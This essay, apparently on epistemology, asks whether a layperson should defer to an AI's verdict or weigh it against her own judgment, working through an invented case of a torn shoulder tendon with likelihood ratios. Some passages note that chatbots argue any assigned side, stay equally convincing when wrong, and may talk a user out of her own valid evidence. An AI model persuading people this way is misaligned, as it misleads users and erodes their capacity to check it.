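The case for replacing a layperson's judgment with an AI's rests on track records. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, she is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If she sometimes overrules the AI, she will usually make things worse. If she instead weighs the two opinions correctly, she will give the same answers as if she had simply deferred to the AI, because it is right 86 per cent of the time even when they disagree. But she will be less sure of those answers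 than of the ones they agree on, which are right 93 per cent of the time.

The policies lead to different answers when she has strong evidence of her own, such as an allergy the AI never asked about. Lange worries that a system with an impressive record will seem infallible, so people will assume that it has already considered whatever they know. If it returns only a verdict, someone who drops her own reasons is left with none. He would have her defer by default but withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

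- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- She has evidence that it plausibly didn't consider.

Lange is mainly concerned with systems that don't give reasons as people do. A chatbot will keep giving reasons for as long as someone reads them, and this affects the two policies differently. Someone who replaces her reasons with the chatbot's verdict has some protection, because she gives the verdict the weight its record deserves and ignores how well it argues. But she will also ignore a visible mistake in its reasoning, such as the wrong age for the patient. The record also has to come from a system that was answering questions, not defending an assigned side.

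Someone who weighs an AI's verdict can easily count it twice. Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. If she also counts its convincing explanation as a second, equally strong reason, she will be 94 per cent confident. But if the AI is equally convincing when it is wrong, as Kenton and colleagues found with judges that were mostly weaker language models, she should have stayed at 80 per cent. The AI may also argue her out of Lange's exceptions by explaining why her doctor is mistaken or why her own evidence doesn't matter.

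She can avoid most of this by writing down her own reasons before she reads the AI's, and afterwards adding only what she has checked. With that precaution, weighing seems the better policy. The AI's arguments can be useful to her even if she can't judge them. In *Do your own research!*, Levy (2022) recommends that laypeople explore expert subjects to understand them better, without trying to settle what is true. A patient who reads this way may have better questions for her doctor.

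### A patient with two pieces of advice

Suppose a woman has a partly torn shoulder tendon and no preference about how to treat it. Her doctor recommends an operation. That evening a chatbot gives her a long argument for trying physiotherapy first, and she can't answer it. In this invented case, her doctor recommends operating at once for 90 of every 100 patients who would do better with immediate surgery, and for 45 of every 100 who would do better waiting.

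She first considers why each adviser took its side. The doctor earns a fee if he operates. She can't see what the chatbot's maker would gain from either answer, but she had typed "Why shouldn't I have this operation?", and the chatbot would have written much the same case for anyone who asked that, so she gives the case no weight. In a new conversation, she describes her age, symptoms and scan, leaves out the doctor's advice, and asks which treatment makes most sense. The chatbot again recommends physiotherapy. Suppose it recommends physiotherapy to 60 of every 100 patients who would do better to wait and to 40 of every 100 who would not.

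Next she checks what she can. The chatbot said that her hospital's guideline recommends three months of physiotherapy before surgery for tears like hers. She opens the guideline, and it does. She then asks to see her referral letter, which wrongly says that she has already completed the three months. She needed no medical knowledge to find this error. Because she has evidence that the doctor didn't consider, this is the last of Lange's exceptions with the roles reversed.

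She tells the doctor about the mistake but doesn't mention the chatbot, so that it won't influence his answer. He now advises her to wait. By the figures above, he gives that advice to 55 of every 100 patients who would do better to wait and to 10 of every 100 who would not. Advising her to wait also costs him a fee, at least for now. In her calculation, she replaces his old advice with his new advice.

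| What she has learned | Likelihood ratio for operating now | Confidence that operating now is better |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor recommends the operation | 2 | 67% |
| Chatbot argues against it when asked to | 1 | 67% |
| Chatbot recommends waiting when asked neutrally | 0.67 | 57% |
| Doctor, with the right facts, recommends waiting | 0.18 (replaces the 2) | 11% |

The last figure assumes that the doctor and the chatbot are independent. If both follow the same guideline, she should be somewhat less sure.

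The referral letter might have been right, and the doctor might have stood by the operation for reasons she couldn't judge. She would then ask how his other patients with similar tears had fared, with and without surgery. She could also look for tests of the chatbot on such cases, but might well find none for the version she used. After that, she could get a second opinion from a surgeon who had seen her scan but neither recommendation, and who wouldn't be the one to operate. If her advisers still disagreed, she could compare the two possible mistakes. She couldn't undo an operation, but she could still have one after three months of physiotherapy, unless waiting would make the tear worse. She should ask both surgeons whether it would.
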